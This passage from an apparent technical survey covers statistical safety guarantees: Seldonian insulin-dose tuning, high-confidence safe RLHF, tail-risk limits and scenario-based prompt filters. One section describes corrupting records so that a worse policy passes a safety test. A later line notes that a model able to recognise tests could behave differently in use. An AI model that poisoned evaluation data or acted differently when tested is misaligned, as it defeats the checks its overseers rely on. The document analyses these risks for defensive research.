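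Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights to lower variance but adds some bias, has the same problem. Their remedy applies when the old and new policies are built from the same multi-step routines. Only the choice between routines then needs a weight, so a 30-step task made up of three-step routines becomes as easy to evaluate as a ten-step task. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that two other popular refinements do not always reduce variance on tasks of fixed length. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) avoids weights by selecting whole records in which nothing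 unsafe happened and training a policy to imitate them, which works only if the data contain such records.

### A limit relative to the current treatment

An absolute limit on low blood sugar would be hard to choose, because no treatment prevents hypoglycaemia completely and some people are more prone to it than others. Thomas and colleagues instead compare the new policy with the current one:

g(θ) = average harm under θ − average harm under the current policy.

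The user can define a day's harm as any number computed from that day's record, such as 1 if there was an episode of low blood sugar and 0 otherwise. The chance constraint then requires a probability of at most δ that the procedure returns a policy that causes more low blood sugar than the current one. Because the comparison is with the current policy, the user doesn't have to choose how much low blood sugar to tolerate.

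A result of No Solution Found is harmless here because the person keeps their current settings. But if those settings cause frequent hypoglycaemia, the limit allows new settings that cause just as much.

A newly diagnosed person has no current settings to keep and needs a dose before the next meal. If the procedure returns No Solution Found, δ does not limit the harm from the dose someone then chooses, so the developer needs a fallback that is justified in some other way.

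### Testing 27 settings at once

The calculator in the experiments by Thomas and colleagues uses a standard formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

A doctor has to tune CF and CR for each person. For a meal with 80 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 adds 8 units of insulin and a CR of 8.5 adds 9.4, so a CR that is too low gives too much insulin and causes hypoglycaemia.

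A doctor proposes a range for each number, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Under the current policy, the calculator draws a pair of values at random from these ranges every day and uses it for all meals. The values have to vary because a person who always used the same pair would produce no evidence about any other. Together the two ranges form a rectangle of possible pairs. The procedure can replace the current policy with any of 27 alternatives, each of which draws from a smaller rectangle that covers a quarter of that rectangle.

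This design has only one random choice per day, so weights don't have to be multiplied together. A day's weight is 4 if its settings fell inside the alternative's rectangle and 0 if they didn't, so the version of importance sampling that Thomas and colleagues use reduces to a simple average over the days inside. Sixty days of records provide about 15 days of evidence for each alternative.

The procedure is quasi-Seldonian because it uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the harm under each alternative policy. It also computes a lower bound on the harm under the current policy. An alternative passes if its upper bound is no higher than the current policy's lower bound. The procedure returns the passing alternative with the best estimated overall score, or No Solution Found if none passes.

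The procedure tests 27 alternatives on the same data, so it computes each of its 28 bounds (27 for the alternatives and one for the current policy) with an error probability of δ/28, or about 0.18% for δ = 5%. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one bound is wrong is then at most 5%, so the procedure can choose any of the alternatives that pass.

The grade predictor's safety test instead used held-out data to test a single candidate. Here the procedure can use all the data for both choosing and testing candidates, but each margin is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be at 5%. Offsetting that extra width takes about three times as much data.

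### Results on simulated patients

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. The overall score penalises the squared distance of blood sugar from its target at every minute of the day, with twice the weight on low values as on high ones. They compared the procedure with a standard method that returns the alternative with the best estimated score and has no safety test.

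The standard method often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. With few days of data, the alternative setting that looks best often does so only by chance. A heavier penalty would not prevent this, because the estimates would still be noisy.

For one simulated adult, the researchers ran 200 trials at each amount of data. The Seldonian procedure never increased low blood sugar, which by the rule of three puts its true failure rate at no more than about 1.5%. It made its first changes after one month of data, and with five months it changed the settings in every trial. (They give five months as "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six.)

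The guarantee caused little delay. The Seldonian procedure began to return changes frequently at around 75 days, which is also when the standard method's failure rate fell below 5%. A doctor couldn't safely skip the test and just wait 75 days, because the researchers found that figure by simulating the same person repeatedly, which nobody can do with a real patient.

To reduce noise, the procedure also used a second simulated patient who responded to insulin in a similar way. The best settings for the second patient would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the first, so they could not be used to dose the first patient. Simulating the second patient still helped to account for day-to-day variation. Without this simulation, the procedure returned harmful settings more often, though still in well under 5% of trials.

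Settings that reduced low blood sugar also increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which the limit did not cover. Thomas and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with a limit on high blood sugar instead. They checked that each of the 27 alternatives would either break this limit or worsen the overall score, so the correct output was No Solution Found. The procedure returned it in all 32 trials. The standard method kept increasing high blood sugar even with a year of data, because doing so improved its score.

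They then repeated the experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, using the same starting ranges for everyone, although the ranges suited some adults poorly. For each adult and each limit, harmful changes occurred in well under 5% of trials. But each adult had only 32 trials, so even a result of no harmful changes can show only that the true rate is below about 9%.

In these experiments, δ applies to each person's data separately. This protects patients better than evidence that a new calculator works well on average, which could hide harm to many individuals. But a doctor who used the procedure on 1,000 patients with δ = 5% could still give worse settings to as many as 50 of them.

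The current policy in these experiments was also easy to improve on. It draws CR at random from the doctor's whole range, including values near 8.5 that cause frequent hypoglycaemia, so the procedure can improve on it just by avoiding those values. Improving on a doctor's single best guess would be harder. The patient is also exposed to the dangerous values throughout data collection, and δ covers only the policy change at the end. Thomas and colleagues do not propose the calculator for clinical use. It ignores insulin still active from earlier doses, and the simulation leaves out exercise.

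### Origins in online advertising

The method comes from earlier work on choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website, where a worse policy loses clicks and customers. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presented an algorithm that limits the probability of returning a policy that performs below a chosen baseline to at most δ. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same researchers, had described how to compute the necessary bound. The algorithm already held out data for a safety test, but the only bad behaviour it could limit was a drop in the performance it was designed to maximise.

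Importance sampling makes such a bound difficult to compute, because a few records with very large weights can dominate the average. The 2015 algorithm can use any of three bounds: a concentration inequality that caps extreme values, a t-test, or a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. In a test on artificial data with a similar long tail, the concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at 95% confidence, while the bootstrap's error rate was around 5%. The t-test made fewer errors than the bootstrap on small samples, because small samples usually miss the rare large values and so give too low an estimate of the new policy's performance. Missing those values would be dangerous for an upper bound on weighted harm, because the new policy would look safer than it is.

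The cautious bound needs more data than the bootstrap. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to build up enough speed to leave a valley, the algorithm needed 900 records to improve the policy with the concentration inequality, or 400 with extra precautions against overfitting, but as few as 50 with the bootstrap. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted in Mountain Car were wrongly declared safe. The advertising experiment had no such errors, but its results come from only ten runs, which could easily miss a failure rate of 10% or 20%.

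A company would want to keep improving its policy, and each round is another opportunity for error. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one worse policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. For ten rounds at δ = 5%, the limit is 50%, not 10%.

### Corrupted records

All of these guarantees assume that the records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens if someone adds false records to get a worse policy through the safety test. In two simulations, one of them of diabetes treatment, the test almost never passed the worse policy on clean data, but almost always passed it once false records made up about 3% of the data. When the test used weighted importance sampling,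 a single false record was enough to get the worse policy through.

Ozisik and Thomas point out that data can also go wrong by accident. A wrongly configured insulin pump could produce that many bad records in a morning. Accidental errors will seldom do as much damage as errors designed to fool the test, so Ozisik and Thomas's results describe the worst case. They also propose a variant that caps the weights, which limits how much any one record can change the result. To set the cap, the user has to know the largest number of records that could be corrupt. A lower cap gives more protection but makes it harder for good policies to pass.

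### Recent work on safe improvement

The insulin procedure either replaces the whole policy or leaves it alone, which wastes evidence if the data support a smaller dose at dinner but are unclear about breakfast. An alternative is to change the policy only for combinations of situation and action that appear in the data at least a set number of times, and to follow the old policy everywhere else. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe this method. According to the 2026 paper, a formal guarantee requires substantial data for every combination. The usual definition of safe improvement allows a small loss, so an "improved" policy can be slightly worse than the old one.

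*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) similarly trains a policy that may abstain in some cases, and uses the baseline policy when it does. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. *SNPL* (2025) is for developers with many candidate policies and several limits. It first shortens the list of candidates in a way that does not depend too closely on the particular data set, then tests the remaining policies against all the limits jointly. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

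Importance sampling can also give wrong estimates when the records leave out people's reasons for their decisions. Suppose a patient overrides the calculator and takes less insulin before exercise, but the records mention neither the override nor the exercise. Exercise also affects blood sugar, so its effects will be wrongly attributed to the smaller doses. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) estimates how a new policy would compare with a baseline, such as standard care, in the worst case that such hidden factors allow. A developer can then adopt the policy only if it beats the baseline even in that case.

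*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a baseline-relative limit to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and a scoring system picks one. The baseline is a single answer, and the procedure chooses a larger N only if a lower bound on the improvement is above zero. Because the procedure tests several values of N, the bounds have to hold for all of them at once. The guarantee is asymptotic (exact only as the number of records grows without limit), so with a few hundred records it is approximate, as with the t-test.

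## Fine-tuning a language model under a limit on harmful answers

A language model is easier to test than an insulin policy. A developer can have the hospital's chatbot answer thousands of prompts before any patient uses it, so the developer doesn't need to reweight old records. It is harder to judge how harmful each answer is, because training produces far more answers than people can read. Developers train a second model to score harm and apply the behavioural limit to those scores.

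### Separate scores for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

Pr(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

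When one answer scores one point higher than another, people prefer it 73% of the time. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model discourages strange text that happens to score well.

When answers get a single score, the people comparing them have to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so it is unclear which a rater should prefer. In Safe RLHF, raters rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also label each answer as safe or harmful. The reward model learns from the helpfulness ranking. A separate cost model learns from the harm ranking and the labels, which push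 its scores above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones.

Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to have a cost of at most zero. But a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so this is not a realistic demand. They therefore limit the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

Many later methods relax the limit in the same way, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025).

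To solve this problem, Safe RLHF subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose the penalty weight, which was difficult in the hiring example. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none combined helpfulness and safety as well. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%.

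This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure how often Safe RLHF returns a violating model. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight λ using the average cost of recent answers, which is a noisy estimate for a model that keeps changing, and it doesn't test the final model on fresh prompts. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with another method that adjusts λ in this way, and estimated that 43.5% of the intermediate models broke the limit. A developer who stopped at a random step would have returned a violating model almost half of the time.

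### A pessimistic limit and a held-out test

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) adds the missing test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, including Thomas, presented it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The behavioural limit is

g(θ) = average cost of θ's answers − τ ≤ 0,

and the procedure may return a model that breaks it with probability at most δ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee. This is a little misleading, since the guarantee is still about expected cost.

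As with the grade predictor, the procedure splits the data, chooses a candidate with one part and tests it with the other. A candidate whose average cost is exactly τ would usually fail the test, so training aims lower:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The factor K is the sum of two margins:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m.

Here B is the number of answers in a training batch, m is the number of answers in the safety test, and t is the multiplier from the t-test, about 1.28 for large samples at δ = 10%. The first margin allows for noise in the batch. The second is twice the margin that the safety test will add, as in the grade predictor's search.

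With B = 128 and m = 4,000, for example, K is about 0.5. The training target is then an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, whereas the safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A candidate that comes anywhere near that target will almost certainly pass.

HC-RLHF solves the training problem with an adjustable λ, as Safe RLHF does. Apart from a constant that makes no difference to training, the amount it subtracts from each answer's reward is λ times

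cost + K × (cost − average cost)² / (2 × standard deviation).

The squared term penalises answers whose cost is far from the average, which further discourages extremely harmful ones. But when K is 0.5, an answer that is already two standard deviations safer than average loses reward if it becomes even safer.

After training, the candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. The theorem limits the probability of returning a violating model to at most δ, provided that the sample average is normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 answers unless a few of them have enormous costs. Because the guarantee relies on this approximation, HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian in the sense used here. The paper's appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, but the cost model's scores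 have no natural maximum. A developer would have to cap them, and the guarantee would then cover only the average of the capped scores.

The printed algorithm has an error that matters whenever τ is not zero. It defines g as average cost minus τ, but its safety test compares the raw cost with zero. If τ is −12, a candidate with an average cost of −5 breaks the limit by 7 points and still passes. The proof makes the same error by treating the raw cost as an unbiased estimate of g. Subtracting τ from every raw cost before running the test fixes the algorithm.

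### Thirty clean runs

The researchers trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, with HC-RLHF and compared them with versions trained with Safe RLHF. The cost model classified 97–99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

These comparisons use the same reward and cost models that both methods trained against, so they mostly show which method was better at optimising those scores. HC-RLHF's gain in helpfulness probably comes from differences in how well the two training runs went, because its limit is stricter and a stricter limit cannot raise the highest achievable reward.

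An outside judge gives better evidence. The paper refers to this judge as GPT-4, although its appendix gives the model as GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper one. It compared answers to 100 new prompts:

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
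| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The differences in helpfulness are too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts, but the differences in harmlessness are less certain. If the two Llama models were equally safe, a gap of 46 to 29 or larger would occur about 6% of the time. If the two Qwen models were equally safe, a gap at least as large as theirs would occur about 10% of the time.

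These results don't test δ, because they compare only one model from each method. To test δ, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 10% and τ = 0, resampling 1,000 training examples from their data for each run. They then checked each resulting model on a large held-out set. Every candidate passed its safety test, and no run returned a model that violated the limit.

Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. This is just under the theorem's 10% limit, and 28 runs without a failure would have given a bound above 10%. The evidence is weaker because the training sets were resampled from the same data, so the runs were not fully independent.

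A bigger problem is that none of the 30 candidates violated the limit, so the researchers would have got the same result without the safety test. More runs of the same kind would not fix this.

Checking the safety test directly would take less computation because it requires no retraining. The researchers could take a model whose average cost is slightly above the limit, test it on thousands of different sets of 4,000 prompts, and count how often it passes. If it passed much more than 10% of the time, the error would lie in the normal approximation.

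A further experiment varied τ, with 72,000 training examples and one run per method at each value. Llama3.2-3B met the limit under both methods at τ = 0, −4 and −7, but only under HC-RLHF at −9 and −12. This is some evidence that the pessimistic limit helps training reach strict targets, though the researchers acknowledge that a single run is not enough to establish a failure rate. The safety test as printed could not have caused this difference, because even at τ = −12 it would have accepted any model whose average cost was clearly below zero.

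### When the scores are wrong

The probability δ covers random variation in which prompts and answers are included in the safety test, but not errors in the cost model. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harmful answer, a larger test doesn't help, just as more data couldn't make up for a mediocre adversary in the method by Luo and colleagues.

Cost models make many errors. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misclassified 14.2% of test answers. Their human raters were not very consistent either, agreeing with each other on safety only 67% of the time. The cost model's errors may also be more common among the final model's answers than in the test data, because training favours answers with low scores, and some of those will be harmful answers that the cost model has misclassified.

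Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts strongly to keywords. For example, when a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, one answer was that picking it is unrealistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues also identify a problem with learning from comparisons. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. If all five answers are safe, the comparisons still push up the score of the least safe one, and can outweigh its label and raise the score above zero. Their cost model learns only from labels and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. However, they still limit the average, and their theorem does not establish a chance constraint. It shows that, with a large enough penalty,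 the best solution to the training problem exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount. It assumes that training finds that solution, and it includes no allowed failure probability δ.

A more basic problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost scores have no fixed zero, so a limit of τ = 0 has no fixed meaning. The cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score would not change how well the model fits the data.

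Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a similar cost model on comparisons in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, a later paper from the same university. Their starting model, before any safety training, had an average cost of about zero, yet the cost model classified only 55% of its answers as safe. If the starting model in the HC-RLHF experiments also had an average cost of about zero, a limit of τ = 0 required little improvement, which would explain why all 30 candidates passed.

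A developer can avoid these problems by having people label the answers in the safety test. The limit would then be on the rate of harmful answers, and training could still use the cost model to find a candidate. For the hospital's limit of 0.1%, people would have to check at least 2,995 answers, which is a lot of reading but a tiny fraction of what the cost model scores during training. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of their labels, and people also make mistakes.

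The prompts can change as well. The HC-RLHF paper states that its guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use, and warns that "prompts may evolve due to shifting language patterns, adversarial adaptations, etc." Harmful requests that were rare in training could become common, or users could rephrase them to avoid detection. The paper leaves handling such changes to future work. The guarantee also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test, which might not be true of a model that can recognise tests.

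### What an average can hide

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can permit a lot of harm, because very safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose each safe answer has a cost of −10 and each harmful one a cost of 10. A model can then meet a limit of zero even if half its answers are harmful. Or suppose 999 answers have a cost of −10 each and the thousandth is a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000. The average is about −9, which is well within the limit.

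Even a one-in-a-million failure rate is a large risk when a language model answers billions of queries, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. At that rate, every billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

Ordinary RLHF is also bad at removing rare failures. It directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer only when the model writes one, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues instead train a second model to find harmful answers that the first one might give, and then make those answers less likely. They tested this on a small model that completed a sentence with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so they could calculate the exact probability of a completion containing a swear word. Under standard methods, this probability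 fell quickly and then levelled off. The new method lowered it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues use the bootstrap in their larger experiments because the t-test is unreliable for such small probabilities. But the bootstrap also fails if the sample contains no harmful answers, since resampling it will never produce one.

### Limits on the tail

One alternative to the average is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm of only the worst answers, such as the worst 1%. Safe answers outside that 1% cannot offset the harm within it. The right percentage depends on the use. A medical chatbot might need to focus on the worst 1%, but the same focus could make a model for creative writing needlessly cautious. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model whose user can set the percentage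 without retraining. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the method performed about as well as training a separate model for each percentage.

Chittepu and colleagues go further and compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every percentile, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a looser requirement that is easier to train with: the improvements across all percentiles must average at least 10 points.

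This sum ignores percentiles at which the new model is worse. A model that lowers the cost by 11 points for 99% of the distribution meets the requirement no matter how much worse it makes the remaining 1%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if no such percentiles remain, which they say is typically the case by the end of training. Developers can also give more weight to the worst percentiles, and a CVaR weighting counts only the tail.

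The weighting made a difference in experiments with Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. This difference could easily be noise, since there were only three training runs. RAD with exponential weights did better. It was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%.

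Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint over situations. Their method is for developers who fine-tune a safe model on new data and don't want to undo its safety training. They keep a set of prompts with approved answers and limit the share ε of these answers that become noticeably less likely:

share of approved answers whose log-probability falls by more than 0.1 ≤ 5%.

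A fall of 0.1 makes an answer about 10% less likely. Since a share changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle, Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the share. With the settings in their experiments, this quantity is ten times the average fall, counting answers that became more likely as zero. The average fall must therefore be at most 0.005, which is much stricter than the original limit. So in practice the method still controls an average, but improvements on some answers can't offset deteriorations on others.

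The experiments used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. When Qwen-3.5-4B was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, its share of harmful answers rose from 35% to 55% with ordinary fine-tuning but was 34% under the limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 79% to 91% with ordinary fine-tuning and was 78% under the limit. As with insulin, a limit set relative to the starting point can preserve bad behaviour that was already there. The limit can also lower accuracy on the task being taught. On school mathematics, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 27% accuracy under the limit and 63% without it.

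All of these methods measure harm better than an average does, but none has HC-RLHF's held-out test, so none limits how often training returns a violating model. A developer could combine these measures with that test. For CVaR, though, the test would have little data, since the worst 1% of 4,000 answers is only 40, and the normal approximation is least reliable for extreme costs.

A limit on the rate of harmful answers is easier to test because an exact calculation can replace the normal approximation. With 4,000 labelled answers and δ = 10%, a developer could certify a rate of at most 1% if no more than 31 were harmful.

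### Limits that hold during training

A final test protects users of the finished model, but intermediate models can also cause harm, because human raters read their answers and a developer may deploy one before training ends. Chen and colleagues therefore require every model the procedure runs to meet the limit, including the slightly altered copies it uses to find out which changes help.

The method needs a starting model known to be within the limit. It adds a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the average cost approaches the limit, which discourages updates that bring the model close to it. The method also estimates how far the current model is from the limit, subtracts a margin for error, and keeps each step small enough that it uses up at most half of the remaining distance. If the estimates at each step are wrong with probability at most δ, the probability of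 a violation anywhere in T steps is at most Tδ, so a long run needs very reliable estimates.

In the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers estimated that none of the models the method ran broke the limit. The average helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the method that broke the limit at 43.5% of its steps.

The experiment changed only eight of the model's three billion parameters. Even so, 300 steps at the stated batch sizes required about 157 million judgements, which the researchers had to simulate with a cost model and a reward model. In their analysis, one part of the judgement count grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so doubling the parameters would multiply that part by 32.

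The largest model in any of these experiments has nine billion parameters, and the experiments on harm evaluate single answers. For an agent that carries out long tasks, harm can depend on a whole sequence of actions. Each observation in the safety test would then be a completed task, so a test as large as HC-RLHF's would require the agent to complete 4,000 tasks.

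## A prompt filter trained on sampled attacks

Developers often use a small, fast classifier, called a filter, to block harmful prompts before a language model answers them. The hospital's developer could train one by collecting N prompts, labelling each as harmful or harmless, and choosing the best filter that classifies all of them correctly. The developer then needs to know how often this filter will fail on a new prompt.

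This is scenario approximation, which replaces a chance constraint with the requirement that a condition hold in all N sampled situations. It can sometimes provide a guarantee from the training data alone, whereas the grade predictor and HC-RLHF needed held-out data for a safety test.

Suppose the developer describes each prompt by ten numbers. A linear filter multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and blocks the prompt if the total is negative. To leave some margin, the developer requires a total of at least 1 for every harmless prompt in the sample and at most −1 for every harmful one. Of the filters that meet these requirements, the developer picks the one with the smallest weights, which separates the two kinds of prompt as widely as possible. This standard machine learning method is called a support vector machine.

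In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) define the violation probability V of a decision as the probability that it fails in a new random situation. For the filter, V is the share of new prompts that fall on the wrong side or inside the margin, so the filter's error rate is at most V. The filter depends on the N sampled prompts, so V varies from one sample to the next. Calafiore and Campi proved that the average of V over samples is at most d/(N + 1), where d is the number of adjustable quantities, here the ten weights. This holds for any distribution of prompts, even an unknown one, provided the sampled prompts are independent draws from it.

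### Why most of the prompts do not matter

Most of the sampled prompts have no effect on the finished filter. An obviously harmless question about visiting hours lies far from the boundary, and the developer would get the same filter without it. A sampled situation whose removal would change the solution is called a support constraint. A convex problem, in which a filter halfway between two acceptable ones is also acceptable, has at most d support constraints for d variables, however large the sample. This is because two boundary lines are enough to fix a corner on a flat map, and d boundaries are enough in d dimensions.

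This leads to a simple bound on the probability that the filter is bad. Pick any d of the N prompts and compute the filter from those alone. The other N − d prompts had no influence on it, so they serve as a fresh test. If the filter's V is above ε, it handles all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). The developer's actual filter is one of the filters that can be computed in this way, and there are C(N,d) ways to pick d prompts out of N. By Boole's inequality,

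Pr(V > ε) ≤ C(N,d) (1 − ε)^(N−d).

The bound is loose because it adds up the probabilities for all these sets of prompts as if the failures never overlapped. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced it with the tail of a binomial distribution:

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d successes in N trials that each succeed with probability ε. No general bound for convex problems can be lower, because the two sides are equal whenever a problem always has exactly d support constraints. Campi and Garatti give the example of finding the narrowest straight strip that contains 1,650 random points, a problem with three variables. Under the new bound, the probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is at most about 10⁻⁵.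 The older bound is 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

To choose N without solving the binomial formula, a developer can use

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + d).

For a filter with ten weights that may fail on at most 5% of prompts, with δ set to one in a million, this gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 prompts. The other bounds give very different answers to the same question:

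| Bound | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Average of V at most d/(N + 1), converted to a probability | about 200 million |
| C(N,d) (1 − ε)^(N−d) | about 1,400 |
| (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + d) | 953 |
| Binomial tail, solved for N | 643 |

As in the hospital's test, tightening δ requires far fewer extra prompts than tightening ε. Lowering δ from one in a million to one in a billion adds only 276 prompts to the 953, whereas N grows in proportion to 1/ε. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, calculate that ε = 0.1% requires 7,992 samples at 95% confidence even with a single variable. Using the binomial tail reduces this to 2,995, the same as the number of clean answers that the hospital's test required. Choi and colleagues suggest making every sampled constraint stricter by a factor such as 1.2, after which 969 samples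 are enough if the uncertainty is normally distributed. But their guarantee is only asymptotic, and the reduction in samples depends on how quickly extreme situations become rare, which a filter's developer is unlikely to know.

### A limit on a procedure, without a held-out test

The scenario theorem is already a chance constraint on a training procedure. Let D be the N sampled prompts, let a(D) be the filter chosen from them, and let g(θ) = V(θ) − ε. Then the theorem states that

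Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

which is the definition of a Seldonian algorithm. The correspondence even includes No Solution Found. If no filter handles all the sampled prompts, the developer has nothing to return, and Campi and Garatti's extended theorem bounds the probability that a solution exists and has V above ε.

With only ten weights, the scenario approach uses data much more efficiently than a held-out test. Suppose the developer has 643 prompts and keeps the same ε and δ. A held-out test needs 270 prompts with no failures, which leaves 373 for training. If there are always ten support constraints, the filter passes only if all ten are among the 373 training prompts. This has a probability of about 0.4%, so the procedure would almost always output No Solution Found. The scenario approach would train on all 643 prompts and return a filter whenever one exists.

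Requiring the filter to handle every sampled prompt is harsh, though. A single mislabelled prompt can rule out every filter or force the developer to accept a very strict one. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) illustrates the second problem with a point that must stay inside a sphere of random radius, uniform between 0 and 1. If the point may fall outside 5% of the time, it can be up to 0.05 from the centre. If it has to stay inside all of 923 sampled spheres, the smallest sphere sets the limit, which averages only 0.001. A filter trained this way might block many legitimate questions to catch one very unusual attack.

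The developer can discard some of the sampled prompts, but then needs a larger sample. With 30 variables, ε = 5% and δ = 0.1%, discarding five prompts raises the required sample size from 923 to 1,535. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends the theory to solutions that break some of the sampled constraints at a penalty, without requiring convexity.

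### Was convexity the obstacle?

Thomas and colleagues gave convexity as their main reason for thinking that scenario methods could not handle their hiring example. They also said that the methods restrict the random variables to specific classes of distribution, but the theorems of the scenario approach hold for any distribution.

The hiring example is also convex, so something else rules it out. A tolerance of 0.1 allows slopes from 0.95 to 1.05, and any slope halfway between two allowed slopes is also allowed. The mean squared error is convex in the slope too. The problem would become non-convex only if the employer used a different measure, such as one that counts large errors more than proportionally.

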